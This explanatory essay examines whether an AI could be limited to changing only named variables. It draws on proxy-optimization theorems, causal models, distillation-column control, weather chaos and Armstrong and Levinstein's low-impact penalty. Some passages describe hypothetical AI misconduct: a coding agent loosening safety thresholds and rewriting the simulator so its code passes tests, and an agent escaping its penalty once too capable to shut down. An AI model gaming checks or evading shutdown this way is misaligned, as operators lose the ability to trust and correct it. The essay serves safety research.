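# Causal links between variables and the difficulty of changing only one

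## The rule that only named variables may change

A side effect is a change that an action causes beyond its purpose. AI safety researchers study side effects because a powerful optimizer, a system that searches for the action that most improves a stated objective, can make large changes to things the objective leaves out. One safeguard they have proposed is a rule that the system may change only the variables named in its objective. But in physical, economic and social systems, changing one variable usually changes others, so this rule may forbid almost every action.

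A target variable is one that the objective names and the agent is meant to change. Any other variable is an unmentioned variable. A side change is any change, whether harmful, beneficial or neutral, that the agent's action causes in an unmentioned variable. The strict rule forbids any action that causes a side change.

### Why anyone would want the rule

The clearest case for the rule comes from a mathematical model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). In the model, a human cares about L attributes of the world but can name only J of them, fewer than L, in a robot's objective. Increasing any attribute raises both the human's utility and the cost of the state. Only states within a fixed budget are feasible, so the attributes compete for limited resources. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot has access only to a proxy utility, a function of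 the J named attributes, and keeps increasing it for as long as a feasible improvement remains.

Their first theorem is that if the robot's path settles anywhere, it settles at a state where every unnamed attribute is at its floor. If one were above its floor, the robot could still raise the proxy by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources on a named one. Their second theorem gives a condition under which this is ruinous. Roughly, going far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either infeasible or bad. Under that condition, for any level of utility, however low, optimizing the proxy eventually pushes the human below that level if an unnamed attribute has a low enough floor.

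The floors matter a lot, as the philosopher Sven Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization*. In Neth's example, utility is the sum of two features, happiness x and beauty y, with floors at zero and a budget of 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. An optimizer that maximizes only happiness ends at about (4.25, 0). If it starts from (3, 3), utility falls from 6 to 4.25, but if it starts from (2, 2), utility rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25. So a partial objective does harm when the things it leaves out matter and currently stand well above their floors. Neth finds it plausible that the world is already at least somewhat "well-rounded" in this way.

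*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that naming more variables would scale as a solution. It imagines a coding agent at an electricity company whose reward depends on having few outages and on passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, then rewrites the simulator so that its code still passes. Anyone who foresaw either trick could patch the objective, but there are too many possible tricks to list. The paper also proves a lower bound on how much information about the designer's preferences a safe objective must contain, and argues that for realistic agents this amount is impractically large. The proof makes the strong assumption that the agent can learn nothing about the value of one outcome (or one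 cluster of similar outcomes) from the value of another.

This is where the strict rule looks attractive. It protects the thresholds and the simulator without anyone having had to think of them.

### Proposition 2 and what it assumes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider this repair, restricting the robot to paths along which every unnamed attribute keeps its starting value. Write a state as (j, k), where j is the named values and k the unnamed ones, and let k₀ be the starting value of k. Define the proxy as Ũ(j) = U(j, k₀), the human's true utility with the unnamed attributes frozen. Proposition 2 is that if k = k₀, then U(j, k) = Ũ(j). This follows by substitution, since U(j, k) is then U(j, k₀), which is Ũ(j) by definition. Every gain in the proxy is therefore an equal gain in true utility.

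In a published review for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one reviewer called the proposition "more a definition than a theorem". That seems fair, because all of the safety comes from the premise that k stays constant, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell introduce by supposing that the robot "can somehow avoid affecting" the unmentioned attributes. Nothing in their model makes this hard. The robot picks a rate of change for each attribute separately, subject only to the budget, and no attribute affects any other. They acknowledge that the real task is difficult, because the set of attributes to protect is large and unknown. Neth adds that holding a feature constant "seems difficult or impossible" if nobody can measure it.

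The proposition also assumes that the designer has the trade-offs among the named attributes right, because the proxy is the true utility function with some values filled in. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) extends the attribute model by dropping that assumption. The agent's objective includes every attribute that humans care about and rises with each one, but may weigh them differently. The Pareto frontier is the set of states from which no attribute can rise unless another falls. The paper proves that, when the feasible states are bounded, an objective of this kind can drive human value down to a given level if and only if some state on the frontier is that bad. For example, an agent that buys ingredients and cooks for a restaurant may have an objective that includes both meals served and customer satisfaction, yet its optimum may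 still be the state with the most meals and no satisfaction. The strict rule doesn't help in this case, because there is no unmentioned variable for it to protect.

Holding unnamed variables at their *starting* values also causes problems when they would change on their own. Another NeurIPS reviewer gave the example of a growing tree whose height the objective does not name. A robot that must keep the height constant has to keep cutting the tree. The solution is to change the baseline, which is the state of the world against which one measures side changes. If the baseline is what would have happened without the action, the tree may grow as long as the robot does not alter how it grows. (One of the early low-impact proposals for AI compares the world with one in which the system never existed.) The proof of Proposition 2 still works if k₀ is replaced with the values that the unnamed attributes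 would have had at that moment without the robot. Nobody can observe those values, so someone has to estimate them.

### An example with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends content to users. The designer cares about ad revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Utility is A + B + C + D. The model represents users' finite attention by requiring that A² + B² + C² + D² be at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designer names only A and B.

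The system starts at (2, 2, 6, 7), with floors at zero. The squares sum to 93 and utility is 17. Without the rule, the optimizer ends with A and B at about 7.07 each and C and D at zero. The proxy rises from 4 to 14.14, while utility falls from 17 to 14.14. The system may well have passed through (5, 5, 5, 5), where utility is 20, the highest the budget allows. Reducing diversity and well-being was therefore worthwhile up to a point, but the optimizer kept reducing them after that lowered utility.

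Under the strict rule, C and D stay at 6 and 7 and use 85 of the 100 units, which leaves A² + B² ≤ 15. The best choice is A = B ≈ 2.74, which raises A + B from 4 to about 5.48 and utility from 17 to about 18.48. This gain carries no risk of ruin, but utility stays below 20 because the rule forbids good trades as well as bad ones. The gain also depends on having unused budget at the start. If D had started at about 7.48, the budget would have been exhausted and A + B could not have risen.

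So far, no attribute has affected another. Now suppose that people who watch for longer sleep less and quarrel more, so that each extra point of A lowers D by a tenth of a point. A can no longer change, because D would change with it. B can still rise to the square root of 100 − 4 − 36 − 49 = 11, or about 3.32, which brings A + B to 5.32, only slightly less than when both could change.

We can then add a link from B to D. For example, long, serious discussions might also run late into the night, so that each point of B lowers D by another tenth. Raising either named attribute now lowers well-being. The agent can keep D at 7 only by swapping A for B one for one, which leaves A + B at 4, so no permitted change achieves anything. The agent would be just as completely blocked if each point lowered D by only a thousandth.

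The signs and sizes of the links matter. If better engagement raised well-being by as much as revenue lowered it, the agent could raise A and B together, D would stay at 7, and the full 5.48 would be available again. To exploit this, the agent would need to know both effects exactly. In general, whether effects can be made to cancel depends on how many independent controls the agent has for the variables it must protect.

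### Causal graphs and interventions

Causal modelling studies links like these. A causal graph has a variable at each node and an arrow from X to Y when X is a direct cause of Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. The gas connection and the knob determine the gas level, the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and if there is meat on the grill, the flame determines how well done it is.

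An intervention, as the computer scientist Judea Pearl formalized it, sets a variable to a chosen value by overriding its usual causes and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. If the knob is on high and someone forces the flame down to low by outside means, the gas level stays high because it is upstream of the flame, and the meat comes out rare because it is downstream. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) states the general principle that a local intervention propagates to the variable's descendants, meaning all the variables that can be reached from it by following arrows, and to no other variables.

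"Changing only the flame" can therefore mean two different things. To a causal modeller, it means replacing one mechanism and keeping the rest. In *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (2026), an intervention sets the variables it targets, and the remaining mechanisms determine the values of all the others. The strict rule is much more demanding because it requires the other variables to keep their *values*. The same change satisfies both requirements only when the objective names every descendant of the target variable, or when the effects on the unnamed descendants cancel out. Otherwise, holding the downstream values steady takes further interventions, such as cooking the steak some other way to get it well done when the flame is low, and each of these has descendants of its own.

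Even the modeller's more modest kind of single change may be physically impossible. The philosopher James Woodward requires, among other conditions, that an intervention on X affect Y only through X. Giving a patient a pill fails this test if the act of giving it has a placebo effect, because the patient's recovery would then not depend only on the drug. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causation and Manipulability* discusses a harder case, the moon's pull on the tides. One might change the pull by using another massive body to move the moon, but that body would also pull on the tides. There may be no physical process that changes only the moon's pull. Woodward answers that we can still use Newtonian theory to work out what *would* happen if only the pull changed, which is enough to make sense of causal claims, though it is of little use to an agent that has to act.

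Pearl writes that in a model of the entire universe, "causality disappears because interventions disappear", since nothing remains outside the model to do the intervening. Other philosophers dispute this. But a strict rule against changing any unnamed variable has a practical version of the same problem, because an agent cannot act without changing its own electricity use and the contents of its memory.

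### Four ways in which variables hang together

The recommendation example contained two different kinds of tie, and there are at least two more that matter for the rule.

An arrow represents cause and effect, which has a direction. In the example, more watching lowers well-being, but a step that improved well-being need not change revenue. An agent can sometimes cut the path between the two variables or offset the effect with a second action.

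A shared resource can link variables even when neither causes the other. In the original model, revenue and well-being draw on the same attention, so they constrain each other only once that budget is used up. Even then, the agent can raise revenue by lowering engagement quality and leave well-being unchanged. The draining that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove comes entirely from this kind of link. Freezing the unnamed attributes works well in their model because a shared budget lets the agent choose which attributes to reduce, which a causal link often does not.

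Markets adjust through other people's decisions. If a large platform sells much more advertising space, the price of space falls, rival publishers earn less, and advertisers spend what they save on something else. Economists use the term general-equilibrium effect for a change that reaches people outside a policy because prices, wages and spending adjust to it. Each step is ordinary cause and effect, but the whole process is harder to contain because it runs through many people at once and can loop back to where it began, unlike the arrows in the grill example. Lower prices, for instance, attract more advertisers, which pushes prices up again. The agent also cannot hold everyone else's responses fixed.

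Some variables are linked by definition rather than by cause. If a list of variables includes both total revenue and revenue per user, raising the total while the number of users stays the same also raises revenue per user, though neither figure influences the other. No skill or technology could separate them. *A Theory of Structural Determination* repeats a standard condition from the philosophical literature, that causal counterfactuals must relate *distinct* events, and these two figures are not distinct in the required way. Whether the strict rule forbids the action therefore depends on which quantities someone happened to list. General relativity provides a borderline case. Its equations link matter and energy to the geometry of spacetime by law, but one cannot specify the distribution of matter and energy without already referring to the geometry, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's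 entry on manipulability suggests that the link is arguably not causal.

### Two ways to relax the rule

How much can an agent still do under the strict rule when its variables are causally linked in these ways? Would a weaker rule allow useful actions and keep the protection? There are two main proposals.

One option is to add a tolerance, so that the rule permits side changes up to a set size. In the example where each point added to A or B lowers D by a tenth of a point, a tolerance of a tenth would let A + B rise from 4 to 5. Someone has to choose the tolerance and the units for comparing a change in well-being with a change in, say, diversity.

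The other is a cut-off by causal distance, which is how remote an effect is from the action. One can measure distance by counting links. Suppose that more watching means less sleep, less sleep means shorter tempers, and shorter tempers reduce the community's well-being. Well-being is then three links from watching, so a rule that covered only effects within two links would include the changes in sleep and temper but not the change in well-being. The count depends on the graph, because a cause is direct only relative to a chosen set of variables. A modeller who left out sleep and temper would draw a single arrow from watching to well-being. One can also measure distance by the strength of the links. If each of the three links passes on a tenth of the change before it, a thousandth of the original change reaches well-being.

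## Changing one purity in a distillation column

Control engineers often need to change one variable without disturbing another, and they can calculate in advance whether this is possible in a given plant. A standard example is the distillation column, a tall vessel that separates a mixture of two liquids with different boiling points. Its operators may want to make one product purer without changing the purity of the other.

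### The column and its two controls

The mixture enters partway up the column. Steam boils the liquid at the bottom, and the vapour rises through a stack of trays to a condenser, which turns it back into liquid. Part of that liquid leaves as the top product. The rest, the reflux, runs back down over the trays. Wherever vapour and liquid meet, the component that boils more easily (the light one) tends to move into the vapour and the heavy one into the liquid. The light component therefore collects at the top, and the heavy one leaves in the bottom product.

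*Robust Control of Ill-Conditioned Plants* (Skogestad, Morari and Doyle, 1988) models a column whose feed is half light and half heavy. The top product is 99% light and the bottom product 1% light. For each unit of feed, half a unit leaves at each end, while about 2.7 units of reflux run down and 3.2 units of vapour rise. Other researchers later used the model as a shared test problem in *The specification and purpose of a controller design case study*.

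An operator can adjust five flows: the reflux, the boilup (the vapour boiled off at the bottom), the two product flows and the flow of vapour into the condenser. There are also five variables to control: the pressure, the liquid levels at the two ends and the compositions of the two products. Keeping the pressure and the levels steady takes three of the flows. That leaves two for the compositions, commonly reflux and boilup, with these effects:

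| Light component in | Effect of one more unit of reflux | Effect of one more unit of boilup |
|---|---|---|
| Top product | 0.878 | −0.864 |
| Bottom product | 1.082 | −1.096 |

These are rates for small changes. They are stated per unit to keep the arithmetic simple, though one unit equals the whole feed flow and nobody would make a change that large. An extra 0.001 of reflux, for example, raises the light component's share of the top product by about 0.0009. The bottom product should contain as little of the light component as possible, so a rise in the second row means that product is less pure.

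Each control moves both compositions in the same direction and by similar amounts, because any light component that doesn't leave at the top must leave at the bottom. More reflux means less top product, so more of the light component leaves at the bottom. Skogestad (1997), in *Dynamics and Control of Distillation Columns*, shows how sensitive the compositions are to the product flows. If the flow of top product rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while the feed supplies only 0.5 of the light component, at least 0.1 of the top product must be the heavy component, so its purity falls from 99% to at most 83%.

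### When a target can move alone

Suppose that small changes in a system's controls have linear effects. Each variable then has a row of numbers, one for each control, as in the table. The change in a variable is the sum of each number in its row times the change in the corresponding control. Let u be the list of control changes, g the target's row, and h₁, …, hₘ the rows of the variables to be protected. An isolated change is a u for which every hᵢ·u is zero and g·u is not zero.

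Such a choice exists exactly when g is not a linear combination of the protected rows. If g = c₁h₁ + … + cₘhₘ, then g·u = c₁(h₁·u) + … + cₘ(hₘ·u), which is zero whenever the protected variables don't change, so the target doesn't change either. If g is not such a combination, subtracting the closest one from g leaves a nonzero remainder r that is at right angles to every protected row. Setting u = r then keeps the protected variables fixed and changes the target by g·r, which equals the squared length of r and is therefore positive.

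This is why the recommendation system got stuck. The row for revenue plus engagement quality was (1, 1), and the row for well-being, (−0.1, −0.1), was a multiple of it. Reversing the sign of one link changed the well-being row to (−0.1, 0.1), which is not a multiple of (1, 1).

The column's two rows are not multiples of each other, so the top composition can change alone. Other variables in a column can be harder to change alone. Skogestad also works through a tiny column with only a boiler, one tray and a condenser. The condenser liquefies the vapour from the tray, and that vapour's composition depends on the tray liquid. The effects of reflux and boilup are 0.750 and −0.748 on the top product, and 2.08 and −2.07 on the tray liquid. Apart from rounding, one row is a multiple of the other, so holding the tray's composition constant also holds the top product's composition constant.

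The condition also implies that if there are k independent controls and r of the protected rows are independent of one another, k − r independent ways of acting remain. In the larger column, protecting the pressure, the two levels and the bottom composition uses four of the five flows and leaves one. Skogestad's full model of that column tracks the composition and the amount of liquid at 41 stages, which makes 82 variables, and five flows cannot hold 81 of them constant while changing the other.

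Economists call this Tinbergen's rule, after the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen. To reach a set of fixed targets, a policymaker generally needs at least as many independent instruments as targets. If a tax cut and an interest rate cut both raise employment and prices in the same proportion, they count as one instrument, so the policymaker cannot use them to raise employment while holding prices steady.

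Satisfying the strict rule is harder than solving Tinbergen's problem. *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies* (Tinbergen, 1952) counts the economic variables "that are not chosen as targets" among the unknowns, so they can take whatever values the equations give. The strict rule makes every unmentioned variable a target that must stay at its baseline value. The number of instruments an agent needs therefore grows with the number of variables its actions can affect, even if it has few goals.

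### What it costs to move the top composition alone

To raise the top composition by one unit and leave the bottom one alone, the changes in reflux (L) and boilup (V) must satisfy two equations:

0.878L − 0.864V = 1

1.082L − 1.096V = 0

The solution is L ≈ 39.9 and V ≈ 39.4. The numbers are large because the two controls' effects mostly cancel. Raising both flows by 39.4 circulates more material within the column without changing how much leaves at either end. This makes both products purer, but only by about 0.55 each. Another 0.5 of reflux then raises the top composition by 0.45 more and returns the bottom composition to its starting value.

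A realistic change, such as raising the top product from 99% to 99.1% light while holding the bottom purity constant, takes about 0.04 more reflux and 0.04 more boilup, increases of 1.5% and 1.2%. If the bottom purity could change, the operator could get the same top purity with about 0.001 more reflux and no extra boilup.

Precision is a bigger problem. If reflux rises by 1% more than intended, the extra 0.4 units move the bottom composition by 0.43, nearly half as much as the intended change in the target. An equal percentage error in boilup would cancel this, but there is no reason to expect two separate valves to have matching errors.

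A 1% error is also optimistic. Skogestad and Morari (1987), in *Implications of Large RGA Elements on Control Performance*, point out that the relevant error is in the change in flow, which can be much larger than the error in the flow itself. If an operator tries to raise a flow from 100 to 110 and gets 111, the flow is about 1% off but the change is 10% off. They doubt that a real plant could get the error in the change much below 5%. At 10%, the bottom composition would move by 4.3 units for an intended change of one unit at the top.

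Skogestad, Morari and Doyle simulated a controller meant to raise the top composition by one unit and keep the bottom composition constant. They made each change in reflux 20% too large and each change in boilup 20% too small. Both compositions rose by about 6 units before the controller brought the top one down to one unit above its starting value and the bottom one back to its starting value.

If neither control can change by more than one unit, the top composition can rise by only 0.025 while the bottom composition stays fixed. This requires changing the reflux by the full unit and the boilup by 0.987 units. If the bottom composition could also change, the top composition could rise by 1.74 within the same limits.

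A tolerance of 0.1 on the bottom composition increases the possible change in the top composition from 0.025 to about 0.104. Almost all of this gain comes from letting the two compositions move together. Each extra 0.1 of tolerance allows about 0.08 more change at the top, so an operator who wants a large change there has to accept one of similar size at the bottom.

Some tolerance is unavoidable. With errors of 1% in opposite directions, even the change of 0.025 could move the bottom composition by 0.022.

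A cut-off by causal distance works badly here. Reflux enters at the top of the column and takes about two and a half minutes to reach the bottom. On a graph with a node for every tray, the bottom composition would be dozens of links away from the reflux valve. Yet reflux affects the bottom composition (1.082) more than the top one (0.878). The effect does not fade because the trays pass the light component along without destroying any of it. A cut-off at ten links, for example, would exclude the largest side change in the system. A cut-off by the strength of the links would include this effect, but it would not relax the strict rule.

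### The relative gain array and what engineers do

Engineers have a standard check for this problem, the relative gain array, which Edgar Bristol introduced in 1966. Each entry in this table, called a relative gain, is a ratio of two measures of a control's effect on a variable. The numerator is the effect when the other controls stay fixed, and the denominator is the effect when the other controls move as needed to hold the other controlled variables constant.

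For reflux and the top composition, the effect is 0.878 if boilup stays fixed and 0.025 if boilup adjusts to protect the bottom composition. The relative gain is therefore about 35. For any system with two controls and two variables, it equals

1 / (1 − g₁₂g₂₁ / g₁₁g₂₂),

where gᵢⱼ is the effect of control j on variable i. A relative gain of 1 means that protecting the other variable does not weaken the control at all, and Skogestad regards values above about 10 as a sign of serious difficulty. The number also doesn't depend on the units, so nobody has to decide how a change in one composition compares with a change in the other.

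A large relative gain also means small errors in the model matter. If one of the four effects were off by 1/35, or just under 3%, the two rows could become exact multiples of each other, making an isolated change impossible. Skogestad and Morari add that this won't happen in a real column, because its four effects vary together. In practice, isolation is hard because of errors in the flows.

A decoupler is a controller that automatically solves the two equations above to find the combination of flows needed to change each composition alone. Skogestad and Morari conclude that engineers "should never" use one on a plant with large relative gains, because the decoupler makes large adjustments that nearly cancel, and errors in them would outweigh the intended change.

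Choosing different controls can help a lot. Suppose the operator sets boilup and the flow of top product directly, and lets reflux adjust to keep the liquid level steady. The isolated change still requires boilup to rise by 39.4 and the flow of top product to fall by 0.5. But the composition is very sensitive to the product flow, which now has its own valve, so an error in boilup no longer affects that flow. A 1% error in either control moves the bottom composition by about 0.006 instead of 0.43. In simulations by Skogestad, Morari and Doyle, errors of 20% did little harm with these controls. The change still needs as much steam as before, so one unit of boilup can still achieve at most about 0.025.

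Engineers can also use feedback, measuring each composition and correcting it with its own controller instead of calculating the exact combination of flows. Skogestad simulated a column where the aim was to raise the top product from 99% to 99.5% light and leave the bottom product the same. The column got there much faster with two simple controllers than it did when both flows were set to the right final values at once. But feedback responds only to errors that have already appeared, so the bottom composition has to move a little before the controller can bring it back. A rule against any side change, however brief, would forbid this method.

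*Method for Evaluating Single-End Control of Distillation Columns* (2009) reports that many plants control the composition of only one product, because this is simple and avoids a conflict between two controllers. Operators then usually make the other product purer than necessary. According to Skogestad's *The dos and don'ts of distillation column control* (2006), the more valuable product should be only just pure enough to meet its specification, but if energy is cheap, it pays to purify the less valuable product further, because less of the valuable component is lost. This also makes the column easier to control.

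The specification for the bottom product sets a maximum for the light component but no minimum. A plant that normally stays well below the maximum can let the composition drift without breaking the specification, though this margin takes extra steam to maintain. The approach works because someone knows which direction of change is harmful, and the strict rule was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

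### The controls are variables too

So far, reflux and boilup have been free to change. But if the objective mentions only the top composition, the strict rule requires them to stay at their current values, because they are unmentioned variables.

A one-unit change in either reflux or boilup leaves the other unchanged, so the row for reflux is (1, 0) and the row for boilup is (0, 1). The target's row, (0.878, −0.864), is 0.878 times the reflux row minus 0.864 times the boilup row. Because it is a combination of the protected rows, the row condition implies that the target cannot change while reflux and boilup are held fixed.

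The same is true of any target in any system. If every control is protected, the only permitted action is to change nothing. Extra controls don't help, because each one adds another variable to protect. This obstacle is stronger than the near-cancellation in the column, since no improvement in precision or power would remove it. It also makes the strict rule unworkable even where Proposition 2 would guarantee that a permitted change is safe.

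Exempting the controls from protection isn't enough, because other variables move with them. More boilup requires more heat at the bottom and more cooling at the top, and so more fuel and cooling water. If fuel use is protected, boilup cannot change. Reflux cannot change either, because changing it alone would alter the bottom composition. The isolated change also sends slightly less material out at the top and more at the bottom, and Skogestad notes that these product streams often feed other units in the plant. If the top product's flow and the bottom composition are both protected, reflux and boilup again cannot change.

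A tolerance works better here than a list of exemptions. The limit of one unit on each control can be read as a tolerance for changes in the controls. More generally, let a be the tolerance on each flow and b the tolerance on the bottom composition. If b is at most about twice a, the top composition can rise by about 0.025a + 0.79b. If b is zero, a = 0.04 is enough to raise the top product from 99% to 99.1%. But if a is zero, nothing can change, however large b is. A workable rule therefore has to tolerate changes in the agent's own controls and in their direct effects, such as steam use.

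Being unable to act is also a problem in a distillation column, because the compositions drift when the feed changes. In Skogestad's simulation, a 1% rise in feed flow with reflux and boilup fixed raises the light component in the bottom product from 1% to about 1.7%. If side changes are measured against a no-action baseline, this drift does not count as one, and the strict rule forbids the agent to correct it.

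## Weather, molecules and the first low-impact proposals for AI

The engineers could calculate the column's side changes because they looked only inside one vessel. The strict rule also covers everything outside it, where the list of changes is practically endless. Any act moves some matter, which slightly changes that matter's gravitational pull. This change spreads through the act's whole future light cone, which is every place and time that a signal from the act could reach without travelling faster than light. The change starts out far too small to measure, but collisions between molecules make it grow.

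### How one electron can redirect the air in a room

The French mathematician Émile Borel argued in 1914 that moving a gram of matter by one centimetre, far outside the solar system, would completely change the paths of gas molecules on Earth in under a second. He ignored the years that the change in gravity would take to reach Earth. The physicist Hammett gives a more extreme case in a teaching note, where the gravity of a single electron at the edge of the universe completely changes the paths of air molecules after about 60 collisions.

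A rough calculation gives the same number. Air molecules are about 0.4 nanometres wide and travel about 70 nanometres between collisions. The electron pulls very slightly harder on the nearer of two neighbouring molecules, which shifts one relative to the other by about 10⁻¹⁴⁷ metres before they next collide. When two round objects collide, a small error in where they touch changes the direction they bounce, which causes a larger error in position by the next collision. Each collision multiplies the error by roughly the distance travelled between collisions divided by the width of a molecule, or about 200. Sixty collisions multiply it by about 10¹³⁸. The shift is then about a nanometre, which is wider than a molecule, so molecules that would have hit each other now miss. The sixty collisions take less than ten billionths of a second.

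Liquids behave in the same way. *On the strong influence of molecular interactions over large distances* (2018) reports simulations of water in which a small shift in one molecule's position grew tenfold every 0.23 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). At that rate, any particle in the universe changes the behaviour of any molecule within 33 picoseconds of the particle's influence reaching it. Distance hardly affects this delay, because a particle ten times as far away exerts a hundredth of the pull, and its effect needs only about half a picosecond more to grow the extra hundredfold. A cut-off by causal distance would therefore exclude effects that end up as large as the ones it included.

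Nobody in the room would notice any of this, because the temperature and pressure of the air stay the same. Weather is a harder case, since people care where a storm goes.

### Lorenz's butterfly

In *Predictability* (1972), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. He left the question open, but pointed out that if one flap can cause a tornado, so can every other flap by any butterfly, and so can the actions of people. A flap could also just as well prevent a tornado. Lorenz proposed that over the years tiny disturbances make tornadoes neither more nor less frequent and at most change the order in which weather events occur. According to Hammett, butterflies can't make it snow in New York in July, but they might make it rain six times that month instead of seven.

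Lorenz thought there was overwhelming evidence that small disturbances grow, although most of it came from computer simulations. Small errors in the large-scale weather pattern double in about three days. Errors in the positions of individual clouds double in hours or less, and after a day or so they cause errors in the large-scale pattern. Halving the errors in observations of the fine detail would therefore extend a useful forecast by a few hours at most.

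In *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (2024), the physicist Tim Palmer explains how this can produce a fixed limit. Suppose a weather model forecasts well for 7 days. Halving the size of its grid boxes adds 3.5 days, because errors at the smaller scale grow twice as fast. The next halving adds 1.75 days, and so on. The total never passes 14 days, however fine the grid becomes.

Palmer noted that nobody had proved this limit rigorously. Pielke, Shen and Zeng replied in *Butterfly effects* (2024) that a butterfly in Brazil cannot cause a tornado in Texas, because friction between molecules dominates at such a small scale. Palmer answered, under the same title (2024), that their model is plausible but proves nothing either way, and cited as contrary evidence *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence* (2024), which uses a simplified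 model of turbulence. The dispute probably matters little for a powerful AI system, because its cooling fans alone disturb far more air than a butterfly does.

The limit may also lie beyond two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) used GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, to search for better starting conditions for forecasts of past weather. Forecasts from those conditions stayed useful for at least 33 days. The gain was smaller in a second model, so part of it probably came from correcting GraphCast's own errors. The result shows that such starting conditions exist, but not that forecasters could find them before the weather happens.

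### A penalty that is the same for every action

The strict rule would forbid every act. Suppose a designer softens it into a penalty, so that the agent loses a point for every variable it causally affects. If there are N variables in its future light cone, the agent loses N points whatever it does. Subtracting the same number from every option leaves their order unchanged, so the agent chooses exactly what it would have chosen with no penalty.

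Measuring the size of the changes doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the penalty is the total distance between where atoms end up and where they would otherwise have been. After a few weeks, any act will have rearranged the whole atmosphere, so an agent that steers a hurricane into a city receives about the same penalty as one that paints a fence.

Designers might not notice the problem during testing. An agent with a crude model of the world predicts that its actions will affect only a few things, so it avoids plans with many side effects, as intended. At least one real weather model misses the effects of small changes. Palmer describes an experiment in which Tobias Selz and George Craig ran pairs of forecasts from starting conditions that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. The small differences grew rapidly in physics-based models but not in Pangu-Weather, a machine-learning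 model. An agent that relied on a model like Pangu-Weather would predict that painting a fence does not affect next month's weather. If it later switched to a better model, it would find that every plan changes the weather. The penalty would then stop influencing its choices, perhaps after the agent had become too capable for anyone to shut down.

### Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, accept that every act changes everything. They try to limit only important changes, and they do it by comparing probabilities. Their AI maximizes

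U = u − μR,

where u is its score on the task (filtering spam, for example), R is a penalty for impact, and μ is a number that sets how much the penalty counts. They put an upper limit on u and make it fairly easy to get close to that limit, so that the AI can't make up for a large penalty with an enormous gain.

The baseline is the world in which nobody ever succeeded in turning the AI on. That world has a definite probability distribution only if it has some chance of occurring. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest sending the "on" signal along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X is the event that the gas blocks it.

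Comparing complete descriptions of the world would not work. A complete description either includes the running AI or doesn't, so it has zero probability under either X or ¬X. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe each world w by a list of large-scale variables, V_w, and treat worlds with the same values as equivalent. Their examples are the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty is then

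R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|.

The AI estimates how likely each combination of values is with the AI on and with it off, and R is the largest gap between the two estimates for any one combination.

The individual variables needn't matter to anyone. The hope is that with millions or billions of them, the AI could not gain much power without disturbing some. Nobody has to measure them, because the AI only has to estimate their probabilities. They don't need perfect definitions either, so the stock exchange's closing numbers could be defined as whatever signal comes down a particular wire.

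Some variables have to stay off the list because they depend too directly on whether the AI is running. Armstrong and Levinstein exclude the AI's electricity use, but they would allow the whole county's if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation. The column's operator needed the same kind of exemption for reflux and boilup.

Their main example of a change that should not count is an election so close that a single vote decides it. The AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who chooses Alice over Bob partly because there were apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins. The breakfast had a huge effect, but nobody could have predicted it, and many other trivial things could have changed the result. Knowing in advance that the AI would be turned on would not have helped anyone predict the winner.

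Taken literally, the formula for R can understate a large change in one variable, and this flaw gets worse as the list of variables grows. Suppose there are 40 yes-or-no variables, each like an independent coin toss, and one of them is whether a war breaks out. There are about 10¹² possible combinations, each with a probability of about 10⁻¹². If the AI makes the war certain, every combination with a war doubles in probability and every combination without one drops to zero. No combination's probability changes by more than about 10⁻¹², even though the chance of war has risen from 50% to 100%. The formula would still detect an AI that forced the world into one particular combination, because that combination's probability would go from almost zero to almost one.

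Armstrong and Levinstein allow for other versions of the measure. One fix is to consider each variable separately and let R be the largest change in the probability of any range of values. This version, which the calculations below use, gives 0.5 for the war.

Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest three quite different measures. The first takes a large set of utility functions, meant to include everything people might care about, and checks that knowing whether the AI was on makes little difference to the expected value of any of them. The second measures how hard the AI's presence is to detect afterwards. If no trace remains of someone who may have lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had very little impact. An ideal reasoner would receive random data about the world at a later date, say 50 years on. The less data it needed to reach odds of ten to one about whether the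 AI had been on, the larger the impact. The third compares only the general shape of the probability distributions over futures with the AI on and off, since a powerful AI would probably squeeze the future into fewer outcomes. They admit that two distributions could have similar shapes and still describe very different worlds.

### Getting the AI to do anything at all

The penalty also applies to the result the designers want, so the AI does nothing if μ is too high. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with such a μ and lowering it step by step until the AI acts. They don't think this is especially safe, because a single step might take the AI from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. There may be no safe setting, since the news that an AI had done anything could affect economic policy and the future development of AI. R is a gap between probabilities, so it can't exceed 1,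 and the penalty can't exceed μ. If the AI could gain more than μ on its task, it would accept even the largest possible penalty.

Their alternative is to exempt the intended result explicitly. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random device picks one if the AI is off. Afterwards someone announces whether the chosen stock did best. The AI then has to keep its impact low *given* a successful announcement. It compares the world in which it picked the winner with the world in which the random device did, which would happen one time in a thousand. Getting rich carries no penalty because it happens in both worlds, but taking over the stock exchange is still penalized.

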